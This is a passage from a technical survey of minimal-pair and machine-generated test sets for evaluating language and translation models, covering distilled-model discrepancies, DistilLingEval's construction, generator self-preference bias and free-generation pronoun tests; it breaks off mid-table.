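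Results for omitted clauses are harder to interpret because the two sentences differ in length. Suppose a correct translation has two clauses of ten tokens each, with average log probabilities of −0.1 and −0.5 per token, followed by an end-of-sentence token with a log probability near zero. Its average is −6/21, or −0.29. If the translation ends after the first clause, where the end-of-sentence token has a log probability of −2, the average is −3/11, or −0.27. The shortened sentence scores higher, so it is counted as an error, even though a model that samples its output would stop there only about 13% of the time. Vamvas and Sennrich take the ensemble's 87.1% as a sign that state-of-the-art systems still omit clauses. That is plausible, but the remaining 12.9% doesn't measure how often they do.

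The machine-generated tests may also contain easier items. Vamvas and Sennrich built them from the output of commercial translation systems and dropped sentences that they couldn't check automatically or that lacked the construction being tested. The genitive test shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635. In one of the lost items, the human translator wrote that Judah lost its land "mitsamt dem Tempel" ("along with the temple"). The commercial system wrote "und seinen Tempel" ("and its temple"), which has no preposition to test, and the tested model did the same. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this bias because they want a test that resembles the models' own output, and a model that doesn't use "mitsamt" can't put the wrong case after it.

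Dropping items from a test can raise scores even if the test was sound. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had three language models check English and Quebec French sentence pairs that native speakers had already judged. They then scored ten small open models on the same pairs. Among pairs whose labels most speakers supported, the open models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main checking model rejected than on those it accepted. Removing all the rejected pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number at random left it unchanged. In a Dutch repetition, the gap was 13.4 points and the rise was 1.6. Higher accuracy on a set that language models helped select therefore does not by itself prove that the original failures were false.

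The "Ding" test avoids this difficulty because almost every sentence has a noun to replace. It has 18,647 human-written pairs and 18,659 machine-generated ones, and the distilled models' failures still fell by three quarters, so lost items can't explain the drop. The case is weaker for genitives, since the surviving pairs may contain the more common prepositions, but the models showed no sign of the fault when translating freely.

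The experiment covers one language pair, in one direction, and models that are tiny by current standards. The discrepancy also can't be used to rank models, because a model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens will show a larger discrepancy for the same sentence. The distilled models' figure is about twice their teachers', which doesn't mean that human German is twice as unusual for them. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend using the measure to compare several test sets on a single model.

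### Pairs as tests of grammatical knowledge

Many researchers use minimal pairs to learn what grammar a model has learned, and unusual sentences may help them do this. Linguists have long used sentences that nobody would say, such as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", to separate grammar from plausibility. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives this practice a mathematical basis.

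In their theory, a writer starts with a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability *ε*. Let *x* be the grammatical sentence for that message and *x*′ a version with one error. Under some further assumptions, their probabilities are approximately

$$P(x)\approx(1-\varepsilon)\,P(m),\qquad P(x')\approx\varepsilon A\,P(m)$$

where *A* is roughly constant and depends on how many errors are possible and on the messages of similar sentences. Subtracting the logarithms removes the message:

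$$\log P(x)-\log P(x')\approx\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon A}$$

The probability of the message, *P*(*m*), cancels out, and the difference depends on how unusual the error is. A pair about an everyday event should therefore be as informative as a pair about an absurd one, provided that both sentences in each pair express the same message.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, some of them deliberately implausible, using models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B. The scores of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. The correlation was generally weaker where the sentences differed more in meaning. When the models' scores for two sentences differed more, people's ratings of them also tended to differ more.

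When Hu and colleagues pooled all the English sentences and ignored the pairing, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence had a higher probability score than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Critics had taken such overlap between the two groups' scores as evidence that models don't grasp grammaticality. Under this theory, the overlap occurs because some messages are much more common than others.

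The argument supports using pairs to test what a model knows, but it gives less support to using them to predict what a model writes. The models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly on standard comparisons. As a prediction of how often models write ungrammatical sentences, a 20% failure rate would be far too high, since Hu and colleagues remark that language models almost always write grammatical ones.

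In one of their examples, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Suppose a collection of texts has 10,000 sentences meant to say "The moon emerges" and 100 meant to say "The moons emerge", and that writers drop the final "s" of the verb 2% of the time. "The moon emerge" then occurs about 200 times, twice as often as "The moons emerge". A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would fail the pair, although it would nearly always use the right verb form when writing about several moons. The derivation excludes such cases by assuming that no sentence in the test is too similar to one with a much more probable message. Improbable sentences are more likely than common ones to break that assumption.

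The theory also assumes that the model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution of the text. Hu and colleagues used models trained only on raw text. The distilled translation models had instead learned the distribution of their teachers' output, so the theory does not guarantee how they rank human sentences.

Of the four faults that Vamvas and Sennrich tested, only the wrong genitive clearly produces pairs that share a meaning and differ by one grammatical error. In another pair, "unerwartet" and "erwartet" are both correct German but have opposite meanings. For the sentence about Judah, the distilled model gave almost the same score to the correct "mitsamt dem Tempel" (−2.58) and the wrong "mitsamt des Tempels" (−2.55). This model may well never have learned which case "mitsamt" requires, but it would be wrong to infer that its translations contain the mistake, since it doesn't use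 the word here.

Passing a pair doesn't prove that a model knows the grammar either. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) examined tests that a program had built from templates. They object to odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", because the oddness may interact with the grammar, and they found that many of the pairs can be solved without grammar. They trained simple models that use only the previous four words, or those words' parts of speech, on speech to and by children. On 11 of 23 kinds of pair in one collection, at least one of these models did better than a neural network trained on the same text. Hu and colleagues answer that loosely matched pairs can also make a model look worse than it is.

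### Weighting the words a model is likely to use

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* offers a compromise for one kind of error, the wrong form of a verb. It keeps the human-made beginning of the sentence but replaces the tester's few verbs with about a thousand. For a beginning *c*, let *v*<sup>+</sup> be the correct form of a verb *v* and *v*<sup>−</sup> the wrong one. The model-weighted score is

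$$\frac{\sum_v P(v^{+}\mid c)}{\sum_v \big[P(v^{+}\mid c)+P(v^{-}\mid c)\big]}$$

This is the probability that the model writes a correct form, given that it writes one of the listed forms. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the wrong one.

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet". A test that compares only "is" and "are" gives the model a full score. With both verbs included, the equally weighted score is 0.5, because the model gives the correct form a higher probability for only one of the two verbs. The model-weighted score is 0.7, the combined probability of "are" and "exist".

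The choice of verbs can make a model's score too low or too high. One test used the sentence "The senators that the skater [verb] are young" with the verbs "like", "hate" and "love". BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences, wrongly preferred "like" to "likes" and scored 0.67. But the verbs it was most likely to use were "meets", "encounters", "sees" and "faces", and it got all of those right. In most other cases, the hand-picked verbs made the models look better than they were. For verbs inside a reported statement, BERT scored 0.89 on the hand-picked verbs, 0.67 when all verbs counted equally, and 0.92 when verbs were weighted by the probability it gave them. BERT had therefore not learned a rule that covers every verb, though it would seldom have written a wrong form.

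The weighted score also depends on decoding. In one construction, BERT would write a correct form 91% of the time if it sampled from all its predictions, and 97% if it sampled only from the most probable 60%. Vamvas and Sennrich agree with the aim but point out that examining everything a model might write is often impractical. A list of verbs can cover one position in a sentence, but not a whole translation. A person also writes the beginning of the sentence, so this method can't show whether the model would do better when continuing its own text.

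### Current collections of pairs

Large grammar tests still use human-written sentences. For *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text, and automatically changed the form of a verb or participle. This gave 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, most of which are languages that hand-made tests could not have covered. The method also has to avoid another source of false errors, because the changed sentence is sometimes correct. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject often takes a singular verb. The researchers therefore counted how often each combination of subject and verb forms occurs in the treebanks and discarded those where agreement is clearly optional.

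In their results, the correct sentence tended to have a smaller margin over the faulty one when the model's perplexity on the correct sentence was higher. We would not expect this link if the probability of the message cancelled completely when the two sentences were compared. But this is a correlation across sentences, and rare words or complicated grammar could also produce it.

Models further trained as chat assistants also scored about 3.3 points lower than their base versions. Jumelet and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that such training can harm fluency in many languages. Another possible explanation is that chat training affects these models as distillation affected the translation systems. Sui found that chat training often makes human prose less probable relative to a model's own writing, which could produce false errors on treebank sentences. Repeating the test with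 sentences written by the chat models would help separate the two explanations.

A Romanian test offers a more direct comparison, although its makers didn't intend it as one. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, wrote 493 pairs by hand and had Claude Opus 5.5 generate 6,000 more for the same 50 points of grammar. Human annotators accepted 5,942 of these. The models' scores, which correct for word frequency and length, were as follows:

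| Model | Linguists' pairs | Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B (multilingual) | 82% | 91% |
| Salamandra-7B (multilingual) | 82% | 90% |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90% | 94% |
| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words of video captions | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-2, trained on the same captions | 73% | 72% |

Popa and colleagues describe the two sets as giving similar results, because they rank the 19 models almost identically. That is a fair summary for someone choosing between models, but the sets give very different failure rates. EuroLLM's rate falls from 18% to 9% between them, and the annotators rejected only 58 pairs, too few to explain the gap.

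The rise for the four pretrained models matches what Vamvas and Sennrich found, but the small models trained on captions did slightly worse on Claude's pairs. Claude may have written sentences that are more probable for widely trained models, or it may have chosen easier examples of each point of grammar. The discrepancy formula can't be used as it stands to tell which, because it compares a test sentence with the model's best output for the same source. A Romanian sentence on its own has no source, so there is no single best output to compare it with.

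## Building test items from machine-written text

To predict how often a model makes a given mistake in use, a tester needs sentences like those the model writes. Vamvas and Sennrich released DistilLingEval, a set of such sentences for English–German translation. It covers eight kinds of error and builds on LingEval97, an earlier collection of about 97,000 human-written pairs. It keeps the English source sentences and changes only the German side.

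### The procedure

1. Collect the inputs. For most errors, Vamvas and Sennrich took English sentences from news test sets of 2009 to 2016. Only a handful of German prepositions invite the wrong genitive, so for that error they added later news, film subtitles, talks and religious texts.
2. Generate the outputs. Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator each translated a quarter of the sentences.
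3. Make the faulty versions by rule, using the same rule as for human translations, such as deleting the prefix "un-".
4. Check that each machine translation is correct in the respect under test.
5. Drop the sentences that the check cannot settle.
6. Measure the distributional discrepancy again. For the strongest system that Vamvas and Sennrich tested, it fell from between 0.79 and 1.13 on the human-written sets to between 0.12 and 0.19 on the machine-written ones. Had it stayed high, they would have needed a different generator.
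7. Add a control with an implausible fault, such as "Ding" in place of a noun, to estimate how many false errors remain.

The control works best if its rule changes a sentence in the same way as the rule under study. Replacing a noun with "Ding" is a poor control for omitted clauses because it keeps the word count the same, while omitting a clause shortens the sentence, which can improve its average score. A better control would delete something that translation systems almost never leave out.

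### Checking the machine's sentence

Reading every machine translation would take too long, so Vamvas and Sennrich used the human translation as a guide. Take the sentence about space probes that "unexpectedly" become faster or slower. The human translator wrote "unerwartet", and the rule turned this into "erwartet" ("expected"). The check looks for these words in the machine translation:

| Machine translation contains | Action |
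|---|---|
| "unerwartet" | Accept it as correct |
| "erwartet" without the prefix | Read it and decide |
| Neither word, for example "plötzlich" ("suddenly") | Drop it |

Few sentences needed manual review. In most of those, the human translator had made the mistake and the machine translation was correct. When the machine translation was wrong, Vamvas and Sennrich used it as the incorrect sentence in the pair and wrote the correct one by hand. These pairs are valuable because a translation system actually made the error, whereas a rule generated the errors in all the other pairs.

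The check covers only the word under test. If a machine translation contains a mistake elsewhere, both sentences in the pair share it, so the comparison still isolates the prefix. More seriously, the check can discard real errors. If a translator leaves out "unexpectedly", its sentence contains neither word and drops out of the test.

Matching words also favours machine translations that resemble the human ones. Vamvas and Sennrich consider this acceptable because the discrepancy still fell so far, but they suggest that human annotators could avoid the problem. The word check rejects "unvermutet", a synonym with the same prefix, but a person would accept it. For each grammatical pattern in BLiMP-NL, a Dutch grammar test that Jumelet and colleagues describe, the makers wrote ten pairs, had ChatGPT generate 90 more and checked those by hand. A language model could do the checking more cheaply,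 but Tang and Qu found that the pairs such a model rejects tend to be the ones that are hard for other models.

A small sample can make thorough checking look unnecessary. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities. They revised the instructions step by step, and one of them read 16 items from each promising version. All 16 questions from the final DROP instructions were valid, but that result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 17%. In a sample of about 100, only 88.7% were valid. The final figure for CondaQA was 72.8%. Generating the questions was cheap, but Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, which they used to remove ambiguous questions and score the rest.

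### What the checks remove

The losses in DistilLingEval differ greatly between kinds of error:

| Error | Human-written pairs | Machine-written pairs | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 31,978 | 6,701 | 21% |
| Agreement within a noun phrase | 24,055 | 10,595 | 44% |
| "Ding" for a noun | 18,647 | 18,659 | 100% |
| Wrong genitive | 3,404 | 635 | 19% |
| Lost "nicht" | 2,561 | 888 | 35% |
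| Omitted clause | 1,104 | 1,025 | 93% |
| Lost "kein" | 554 | 201 | 36% |
| Lost "un-" | 408 | 180 | 44% |

Some genitive pairs disappeared because DeepL avoided the construction. In the sentence about Judah, for example, it wrote "und" instead of "mitsamt", so no annotator could have made a genitive pair from its translation. But a sentence with "unvermutet" contains the construction and fails only the word check. Vamvas and Sennrich don't report how many of the 2,769 lost genitive pairs fall into each group, so it is unclear how many a human check would have saved.

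If 19% of the genitive pairs survive, a tester who wants 1,000 of them needs to start with about 5,400 human-written pairs. Because the losses are uneven, they also change the mix of errors. Subject–verb agreement makes up 39% of the human-written pairs but 17% of the machine-written ones, while "Ding" rises from 23% to 48%. An average over the whole machine-written set would therefore depend mostly on a fault that the systems don't have, so each kind of error needs its own score.

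*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly uneven losses in a test for judges, language models that grade the output of other models. For each item, a model writes two conversations about the same document and puts a single flaw into one of them. Of 1,200 such pairs, 652 passed all the checks, with a pass rate of 82% when the flaw was an unjustified refusal and 17% when it was a disorganised answer. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a disorganised answer has to present the right facts in a bad order. When the disorder was too mild, the checking model found no flaw, and when it was too strong, the answer often distorted a fact, which made it a different flaw.

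Another approach is to choose the construction before generating any sentences. For the grammar test in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), GPT-4o wrote English sentences to fit templates that require the construction. Software then rebuilt each sentence in 96 grammars, and the researchers made the faulty versions by rule. Items dropped out here too, but the researchers could still select 100 pairs per construction for every grammar. This approach is harder to use for translation. A tester could instruct DeepL to use "mitsamt", but the result would no longer be what DeepL writes by itself.

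### Whether losing rare cases is a bias

Vamvas and Sennrich expect machine-written references to use a construction mainly where it is unambiguous, which removes many of the rare and difficult cases. They call this a desired bias. Suppose that a construction comes in several kinds, that kind *k* makes up a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of all its uses, and that the model gets it wrong at a rate *e*<sub>k</sub>. The overall error rate is then

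$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

For example, a model might make an error 1% of the time after "seit" and 20% of the time after "mitsamt". If human translators use "seit" in 70% of cases and "mitsamt" in 30%, a test on their sentences gives an error rate of 6.7%. If the model uses "mitsamt" only 1% of the time in its own writing, its error rate in use is about 1.2%. Both rates are correct for their own mix of the two words, but only the lower one predicts how often users will see an error.

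This argument assumes that the generator avoids the same constructions as the tested model. In the Judah example it does, since the distilled model's translation was identical to DeepL's. A model that used "mitsamt" more often than the commercial systems would get too good a score. The argument also concerns how often errors occur, but some rare errors matter more than common ones. Losing a negation in a medical leaflet is serious even if it happens once in ten thousand sentences. A tester can collect such cases in a separate set and report the result separately from the usual error rate.

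Losing difficult cases is harder to defend when a model also writes the inputs. Gill and colleagues gave five models both the human-written and the machine-written questions. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written questions. The order of the models stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA. The strictest CondaQA score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of a passage. By that score, Llama-3.3-70B was the best of the five on human-written items, with 51%, and the worst on machine-written ones, with 36%. The percentages are consistent with sets of only about 43 questions, so the exact order is uncertain. Researchers who compared the two kinds of item without knowing which was which often preferred the machine-written ones, because these followed the guidelines more closely. Checking that items are valid therefore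 doesn't guarantee that a test is as hard as the one it replaces.

Asking a model for more variety may not bring back the difficult cases. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied questions that models write about documents for use as training data. The questions clustered around the most conspicuous passages, even when the prompts differed, and were sometimes about leftover web formatting. Assigning each question a passage in advance reduced the clustering, and test builders could do the same.

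### Choosing the generator

If the tester uses the tested model's best translation as the reference, the text is as close as possible to the model's own output, but the ranking adds almost nothing. Let *ŷ* be the translation to which the model gives the highest score. If *ŷ* is correct, the rule makes a faulty copy, which cannot score higher than *ŷ*, so the model passes. If *ŷ* contains the fault, the tester writes a corrected version, which cannot score higher either, so the model fails. The result depends only on whether *ŷ* is correct, which the tester already learned by checking it. There can be exceptions, because the usual search methods don't always find the highest-scoring translation, but in effect the tester has counted errors in freely generated text.

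Text from other models avoids this circularity, at the price of some remaining discrepancy. The options compare as follows:

| Generator | Closeness to use | Comparing models | Correct labels | Ageing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Closest | Poor, since each model gets different sentences | Checking must start again for each model | Each new version needs a new set | High |
| One other model | Depends on how similar the two models are | Good, except for the generator itself | One check serves all tested models | Falls behind newer models | Low |
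| Several other models | Less dependent on one model's habits | Better, since no generator writes most of the items | Models can also correct each other | Testers can replace one generator at a time | Moderate |
| Paraphrase or round-trip translation of human text | Machine wording, human content | Depends on who rewrites the text | Human label still holds if the meaning survives | Content lasts longer than wording | Low, plus a check of meaning |

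Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back. Vamvas and Sennrich suggest it for conversations, where no source sentence fixes what the reply should say. It gives a human reply machine wording while keeping most of its content. Rewriting can change the meaning, however. In Gill and colleagues' study, one of the researchers judged 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's paraphrases valid, but outside annotators accepted only 77%. The same annotators accepted 65% of the human-written paraphrases, so human text needs checking too.

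Machine-written test sets go out of date because newer models write differently. A higher discrepancy for a new model than for an old one doesn't prove that a set is out of date, because discrepancies are not comparable between models. A better check is to generate a fresh set from the same inputs and compare the two sets on the new model. RankJudge's automatic procedure lets testers regenerate the whole set when a better generator appears. Human-written tests go out of date because models may have seen them in training. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models did relatively worse on machine-written tests than on well-known human-written ones, and traced this to such exposure.

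### When a test favours the model that wrote it

The most direct way to check whether a model has an advantage on test items it wrote is to replace the generator and repeat the test. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in the main version of RankJudge. When Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place among 21 judges, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 kept nearly the same order. The second ranking used 107 pairs, compared with 652 for the first, so chance may explain part of the movement, but each model ranked higher on the conversations it had written, as we would expect if generators have an advantage.

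Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the advantage in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated them. The model that had written the texts then graded the translations. Let *r*<sub>ij</sub> be the average rank of model *i* in the test by model *j*, where 1 is best. With *n* models, the bias of model *i* is

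$$b_i = r_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_{ij}$$

A negative bias means that the model ranks itself higher than the other models rank it. For translation into English from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo, Claude's average rank was 1.12 in its own test and 1.56 and 1.78 in the other two models' tests, so its bias was −0.55. Each of the three models came first in its own test.

Xu and colleagues then let an independent program grade the translations, to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it:

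| Model | Writes the texts | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Most of Claude's bias thus came from the grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from the writing. One cause of the writing bias is that models write repetitive text in languages they know poorly. In 22% of Gemini's texts, at least ten four-word sequences were repeats, and the models translated their own repetitive texts better than their competitors did. The writing bias was closer to zero with the 50 most varied of 200 texts than with the 50 least varied (for example, −0.17 versus −0.24 for Gemini).

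When the models translated English texts into Aymara or Bemba, no bias exceeded 0.15 in size. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade chat tests in English and Korean. The bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but about −0.21 in both languages for GPT-4.1, almost the same as in Bemba. The paper's report of a near-zero bias in these tests therefore does not hold for GPT-4.1, and using a language that a model handles well does not reliably prevent bias.

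A second cause applies to tests with an answer key. Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average of a group of reference models and compared this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-written one. Across seven models, the ratio was on average 0.103 higher on the model's own test in mathematics and 0.058 higher in general language understanding. They then estimated three possible causes separately:

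| What the tested model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key, for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

A model that writes a test and puts a wrong answer in the key tends to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. The wording of the questions mattered least, which supports paraphrasing as a way to build items, at least for questions with an answer key. Combining tests from different generators also reduces bias. After the models had reworded each other's questions and helped correct each other's answers, the remaining bias was 0.031 for an even mixture of tests from three generators and 0.008 for one from seven. The full method uses about 30% more tokens.

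Several other studies found little or no advantage for the model that wrote the test. GPT-4.1 wrote *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting social roles, and the researchers rebuilt it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini did best on both versions, so GPT-4.1 did not gain the lead by writing the test. The gaps between models can still change when their ranking does not. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a test for models that evaluate the work of AI agents, one evaluator was 9.1 points more accurate on records of its own work than on other records, while another was 15.7 points less accurate. The researchers attribute both gaps mainly to differences in how hard the records were to judge. Comparing a model's results on its own items with its results on others can therefore mislead in either direction unless the items are equally difficult.

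*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of stories that mix Chinese and English, in which GPT-5.6-Sol had four roles: it wrote the prompts, identified the language switches in each story, was one of two judges and took the test itself. The ranking didn't change when the researchers excluded its scores for stories by GPT models. For the shorter stories, however, its scores for those models were about half a point out of 20 too favourable compared with human ratings. It is therefore worth using different models for writing and grading, even when the ranking looks stable.

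In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) found that two small models, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, showed little preference for contexts they had written themselves. Both models wrote contexts in which 200 strange sentences, such as "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", would make sense. Each model then rated the sentences from 1 to 7, once with its own contexts and once with the other model's. For the sentences that already made the most sense, both models gave higher ratings with the other model's contexts.

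This result is consistent with the larger biases, because Olsen and Padó measured ratings of a sentence, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how models rank against each other. The two small models also had no shared answer key where they could repeat their mistakes. Size may matter too, since G. and Lindsey found that chat models hardly treat their own text differently at about 2 billion parameters, and that the difference grows with size. Phi-4 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and Llama has 8 billion.

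None of these studies tests a set like DistilLingEval, where the score is the probability of a sentence. In such a set, the rule determines which sentence is faulty, so no judge is needed, and a shared answer key causes no bias as long as the check works. But a model will usually give its own sentences a high probability, so a model that generates the items and also takes the test should have an advantage over the other models. Vamvas and Sennrich avoided this by generating the sentences with commercial translators and testing models they had trained themselves. If a tested model has to supply some of the items, the tester can score each model with and without those items.

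### When human-written items are better

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend human-written pairs, or machine-written pairs that the tester has deliberately made unusual, for testing interactive translation and products in which a customer prescribes the translation of technical terms. A set with a low discrepancy would be wrong for these uses because it removes the difficulty under study.

Human-designed pairs are also still useful for testing what grammar a model has learned. Hu and colleagues used collections that differ in plausibility for this purpose. SyntaxGym avoids implausible sentences, while SCaMP has separate plausible and implausible parts. A model that handles a rule well in the plausible part but badly in the implausible part may depend on familiar wording. Machine-written sentences would rarely include enough implausible cases for this comparison.

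The same goes for the parts of a test that represent the user. People write the questions and requests in most products, so machine-written questions make a test less realistic, even if machine-written references make it more realistic. Gill and colleagues conclude that reliable human annotators are still vital for new tests of unusual and complicated cases. Human text is also safer for inputs in languages that models write poorly, because repetitive machine-written texts can favour the model that produced them.

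## Replacing ranking with free generation

When Müller and colleagues published their German pronoun test in 2018, they warned that it doesn't show what a translation system will write. The system reads human-written German during scoring but continues its own German when it translates, and they left open how much this difference matters. A tester can find out by letting the system translate and checking which pronoun it writes.

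### From a ranking test to a writing test

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, replaced ranking with free generation in the pronoun test and several similar ones. They kept the source text and dropped the finished translations. Each system translated the source freely and passed an item if a program found the right word and none of the wrong ones in its translation. The pronoun test lists the right word for every item. For tests without such a list, the researchers compared the correct translation with the faulty one and extracted the words that differed.

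One item reads "The prototype has passed every test, sir. It's working." The German word "Prototyp" is masculine, so "it" should become "er". The program looks for "er" in the translation of the second sentence, and the system fails if "sie" or "es" appears there.

Some tests need human-written text even after this conversion. DiscEvalMT, an English–French test, checks among other things whether a system translates a repeated word the same way twice. If "attack" was translated as "attaque" in the first sentence, it should be "attaque" again in the second. The right answer depends on the first translation, so the tester has to force the system to use a given translation of the first sentence.

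Post and Junczys-Dowmunt compared English–German translation systems that had the same design and were trained on the same two collections of text. One came largely from web pages in both languages. The other consisted of German originals that a machine had translated into English (back-translation). The systems differed in which collection supplied passages of several sentences and which supplied only single sentences.

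| Source of longer passages | Ranking, all items | Writing, noun in an earlier sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.2% |
| Both collections | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Back-translated text only | 77.9% | 70.5% |

The two systems trained on longer passages rank the pronouns almost equally well, but when they generate text freely, the one trained on passages from both collections scores 23 points lower than the other.

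The ranking column covers all 12,000 items, but the writing column leaves out the 2,400 in which the noun and the pronoun share a sentence. On those easier items, the weaker system wrote the right pronoun 74.3% of the time and the stronger one 73.2%. Adding them back gives writing scores for the whole test of about 53% for the weaker system and 71% for the stronger one. Leaving them out therefore explains only about 5 points of the weaker system's 29-point drop.

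When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the weaker system got 94.3% of the items right if the answer was "es", but only 29.9% for "sie" and 20.7% for "er". The stronger system got 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8%. The weaker system seems to write "es" by default. In the training data that Müller and colleagues used, "it" was translated as "es" four times as often as "sie" and almost six times as often as "er". A system that always wrote "es" would score about 33% on these items, which is what the system without longer passages scored.

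### The same items with a human-written beginning

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt then reran the writing test on the same items, but forced each system to follow the human translation up to the word before the pronoun. They did the same for French.

| Source of longer passages | German, free | German, forced | French, free | French, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both collections | 47.8% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 74.7% |
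| Web collection only | 41.9% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Back-translated text only | 70.5% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 75.7% |

Comparing ranking with writing changes several things at once, including the items, the rule for passing and the text after the pronoun. Here only the source of the German before the pronoun changes, while the system, the English text, the items and the rule stay the same. The weaker system's gain of 24 points must therefore come from the human-written beginning.

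However, that beginning could raise the score either by changing which pronoun the system predicts or by making the check more accurate. For example, if a system translates "prototype" as the neuter noun "Modell", the correct pronoun is "es", but the program accepts only "er". Forcing "Prototyp" removes this error. The stronger system could also lose points this way, yet with it the score rose only 0.6 points in German and fell 1.6 in French. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 24 points, unless the weaker system chooses unexpected nouns far more often.

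The human-written beginning thus hid a fault that the weaker system shows in use. In Vamvas and Sennrich's experiment, by contrast, human-written references made systems look worse than they were.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt don't establish why the weaker system does so much better after human German. One possible reason is that some German web pages are machine translations, often produced one sentence at a time, with "es" where "er" or "sie" belongs. A system trained on passages from such pages could learn that "es" tends to follow machine-like German and that the correct pronoun tends to follow human German. It would then be more likely to write "es" after its own output. The system that took its passages only from the web collection shows the same pattern, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

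### Scoring errors and sampling noise

Searching for a word takes little compute, but it can fail good translations and pass bad ones. The following invented examples come after a sentence about a prototype, so the program looks for "er".

| English | Translation | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's working. | Er funktioniert. | Yes | Pass |
| It's working. | Sie funktioniert. | No | Fail |
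| It's working. | Der funktioniert. (colloquial) | Yes | Fail |
| It's working, as you can see. | Er funktioniert, wie Sie sehen. | Yes | Fail |
| He says it's working. | Er sagt, alles funktioniert. ("He says everything is working.") | No | Pass |

The fourth translation fails because the program ignores capital letters and so treats "Sie" ("you") and "sie" ("she" or "it") as the same word. The last one passes because "er" happens to appear as the translation of "he". Post and Junczys-Dowmunt acknowledge that the check misses some correct answers and accepts some chance matches. They checked a sample by hand and trust only the large differences.

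The problem can be worse when the expected answer is more than a pronoun or has many alternatives. On a Russian test of formal and informal address, the best system ranked 95.0% of the pairs correctly but passed only 16.9% of the writing items. Without a human check of the failures, it's unclear how many of the failed translations used the wrong form and how many expressed the right one in other words.

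Free generation also adds noise if the system samples its output. Suppose a test has *n* items, the system writes the right word on item *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the tester runs each item *k* times. The standard error of the average score, SE, is given by

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right]$$

Repeated runs shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more items reduce the whole error. For example, suppose half the items have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.3. With 200 items and one run each, the standard error is 3.5 points. Ten runs per item lower it to 2.3 points, but ten times as many items with one run each lower it to 1.1. Greedy decoding removes the variation between runs, but the result then describes only greedy output. DiscEvalMT has 200 pronoun items. On its writing version, the three systems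 trained on longer passages scored between 59.0% and 62.5%, too close to rank them.

### What multiple-choice options add

Outside translation, researchers have mostly compared free answers with multiple-choice tests. In a typical multiple-choice test, the model reads all the options before it answers, so it can eliminate some or work backwards from them. The pronoun test doesn't allow this, because the system scores each translation separately.

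In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how well several scoring methods predict whether a model's free answer is correct. They used hard mathematics problems, for which a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

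| Method | Agreement with the checked free answers |
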